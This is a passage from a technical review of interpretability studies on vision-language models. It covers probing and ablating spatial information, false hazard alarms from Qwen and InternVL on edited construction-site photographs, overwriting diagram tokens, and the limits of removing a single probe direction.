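Position directions clearly outperform random directions on the What'sUp pictures, which each place two of the benchmark's photographs of objects side by side. On COCO, which is closer to ordinary use, position directions correct about twice as many failures as random ones, but the numbers are small. On Gemma's left-right questions, position directions corrected 9 of 41 failures and random directions corrected 7.

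### False alarms on construction sites

These studies mostly used questions that the model could answer. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (November 2026) concerns one that models usually get wrong, whether a worker is close enough to an excavator to be in danger. A model could raise a false alarm because it has not recognised the worker or the machine, has not encoded the distance between them, or associates workers and excavators with danger.

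To separate these causes, Zhou started from 723 site photographs. A program removed every worker from each photograph, then made two versions by pasting one worker back either near the excavator or far from it at a similar height in the picture. Manual screening left 355 pairs, or 710 images. Zhou asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

Qwen answered "HAZARD" for about 85% of the near images and 76% of the far ones, and InternVL did so for all 710 images. Distance made little difference to Qwen's false alarms. It still answered "HAZARD" for 66% of the quarter of far images with the most distant workers.

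The probes performed much better than the models' answers. In Qwen, probes detected the worker and the excavator almost perfectly. On held-out scenes, a probe for near versus far had an AUC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own scores. The models also responded somewhat to distance, giving the near image the higher hazard score in 79% of Qwen's pairs and 73% of InternVL's.

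Zhou then ran the models on the same 355 scenes with no worker in them. A positive score below means the model favors "HAZARD" over "SAFE" at the first token of the answer.

| | No worker | Worker far away | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average score | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Qwen, answered "HAZARD" | 11% | 76% | 85% |
| InternVL, average score | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |
| InternVL, answered "HAZARD" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

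For Qwen, adding a distant worker raised the score by 1.48, and moving that worker next to the machine raised it by another 0.62. The first effect is 2.4 times the second in Qwen and 3.2 times in InternVL. Zhou takes this as evidence that the presence of both worker and excavator affects the score more than their arrangement does. Qwen's fault is that a distant worker is enough to raise its score above zero. The ratio alone would not show a fault, because there is no hazard without a worker, and a good model should also raise its score when one appears.

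This explanation fits Qwen better than InternVL, which answered "HAZARD" even when the scene had no worker. InternVL also gave that answer for 52% of unedited photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. It seems to answer "HAZARD" for almost any construction scene when the question mentions the danger.

### Trying to remove the false alarms

Zhou next searched Qwen for a component that causes the false alarms. A probe at layer 20 could distinguish far images with a false alarm from those without one (AUC 0.80). Shifting the last token's hidden state against the probe's direction raised the share of far images judged safe by only 0.3 percentage points. Switching off single neurons moved this share up or down by at most about 5 points. Switching off the eight attention heads that responded most to distance narrowed the gap between near and far scores by 11%, while switching off eight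 control heads had almost no effect. The gap narrowed because scores for near images fell, so this did not reduce false alarms.

By contrast, swapping the last token's hidden state at layer 26 between the two images of a pair fully reversed the gap. This shows that the answer depends on that state, but it gives little information about how the model reaches the answer, because by that layer the state already contains nearly everything needed for the output.

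Zhou also compared each intervention with requiring a higher score before counting an answer as "HAZARD". Anything that lowers all hazard scores will clear more far images but also miss more real hazards, and a stricter threshold does the same without any intervention. Intervening on one group of heads seemed to reduce false alarms by 15 points, but the comparison showed that a higher threshold would have done as well.

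Only one intervention did better than adjusting the decision threshold. It shifted the hidden state only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. The share of far images judged safe rose from 22% to 58%, while the share of near images judged hazardous fell from 86% to 78%. With a stricter threshold that caught the same share of hazards, only 36% of the far images were judged safe. In InternVL, no version of this intervention changed any answer.

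The improvement depends on the probe, which was already better than the model at this task. The mean of the accuracies on near and far images is 75% for the probe alone and 68% for the corrected model. The result shows that the hidden state contains information that can be used to correct the answer, but not that Qwen normally relies on it.

The probe also failed on 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a violation of a safety rule about the excavator's reach. Its AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Qwen flagged 93% of the violations but cleared only 11% of the safe scenes, so the editing does not explain the false alarms. However, the evidence that Qwen encodes the distance but does not use it in its answers comes only from the edited pairs. In real photographs, with several workers and odd viewpoints, it may not encode the distance well.

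### Overwriting parts of a diagram

On their diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows, Yoshida and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B uses the image tokens from which their probes could read an answer. One layer at a time, they took every image position where the probe beat chance and replaced its hidden state with the average over all images and positions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen positions. The table gives the difference between the two effects in percentage points, so −50 means that overwriting the probe's positions lowered the model's score by 50 points more than overwriting random ones.

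| Property | Vision encoder, layer 14 | Vision encoder, layer 27 | Language model, first layer | Language model, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a node | −46.7 | −55.7 | −52.0 | −10.4 |
| Colour of an arrow | −4.8 | −32.9 | −28.8 | −30.7 |
| Whether an arrow exists | −0.8 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Direction of an arrow | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 |

Overwriting the probe's positions greatly reduced accuracy on a node's shape. The same test on flowcharts cut accuracy on a node's colour by 75–77 points in these two encoder layers. At layer 35 of the language model, it had almost no effect on any property, as expected if the model has moved the information to the text tokens by then.

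The last row is uninformative. The model was already barely better than guessing at telling an arrow's direction and whether a path connects two nodes, so changing its activations could not lower its accuracy much. For counting arrows, the probe beat chance at almost every position, so the main test and the control overwrote the same tokens and the difference between them had to be zero.

Whether an arrow exists is a different case, because the model got 81.2% right, which left plenty of room for its accuracy to fall. Probes on single patches predicted this property poorly, so the positions they picked out may not be the ones that matter.

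Even the large drops show only that the model needs the patches around a node, not that it uses the particular direction the probe found. The positions where a probe reads a node's shape best lie on or near the node, so overwriting them erases everything about the node, including its letter, whereas most random positions lie in the background. To test whether the model uses the probe's direction for shape, one could remove only that direction and check that accuracy on shape falls while accuracy on colour does not.

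### The limits of removing one direction

Removing a probe's direction may not remove the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this on small sequence models and on language models with up to 410 million parameters, using tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After removing the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered hidden states, and it was as accurate as the old one. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after in a transformer that tracked brackets, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another model that tracked whether the number of ones was odd or even.

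Jiang gives a simple example of how this happens. Suppose a hidden state stores a yes/no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second number. If the model also reads the first number, its answers get much worse, although the state still contains y. If the model reads the second number, its answers don't change, although it depends on y. So neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the property.

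A better test is to remove the probe's direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenter then compares the model's drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. On two of Jiang's tasks, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions.

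This method often had to remove about 100 of the 128 dimensions, and on the bracket task, removing that many random directions was also very damaging. In the larger models, it usually reached its limit of 256 directions before probe accuracy fell to chance. It also doesn't remove information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

These results weaken some of the null findings on construction hazards. Shifting the hidden state along one direction did not remove Qwen's false alarms, but the model may encode the same tendency in other directions. Zhou draws a similar lesson from the failed ablations, since a model may respond to a blocked route by switching to another, such as the backup that Cui and colleagues found in the language model.

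A direction can also be readable without having any specific effect on the output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on images use image-related directions when they solve problems given only as text. Some problems were spatial, such as following instructions for moving around a grid, and others were purely logical. One of the models, BAGEL, can both interpret and generate images, and it processes them differently for each task. For each kind of processing, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states of text and image tokens and removed that direction.

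Removing the direction for image generation lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logical ones, and none of 22 random directions matched this. Removing the direction for image interpretation had no selective effect, although a probe that read only this direction reached an accuracy of 0.73. By Jiang's argument, the information might have survived in other directions, so Zhang and colleagues also removed up to 32 at once. That lowered accuracy on logical problems at least as much as on spatial ones, so it didn't isolate spatial information either.

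The intervention that improved image generation by 16.8 points also lowered BAGEL's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by 53.6 points. The direction evidently carries more than spatial information, which a comparison with only a few logical problems had not shown.
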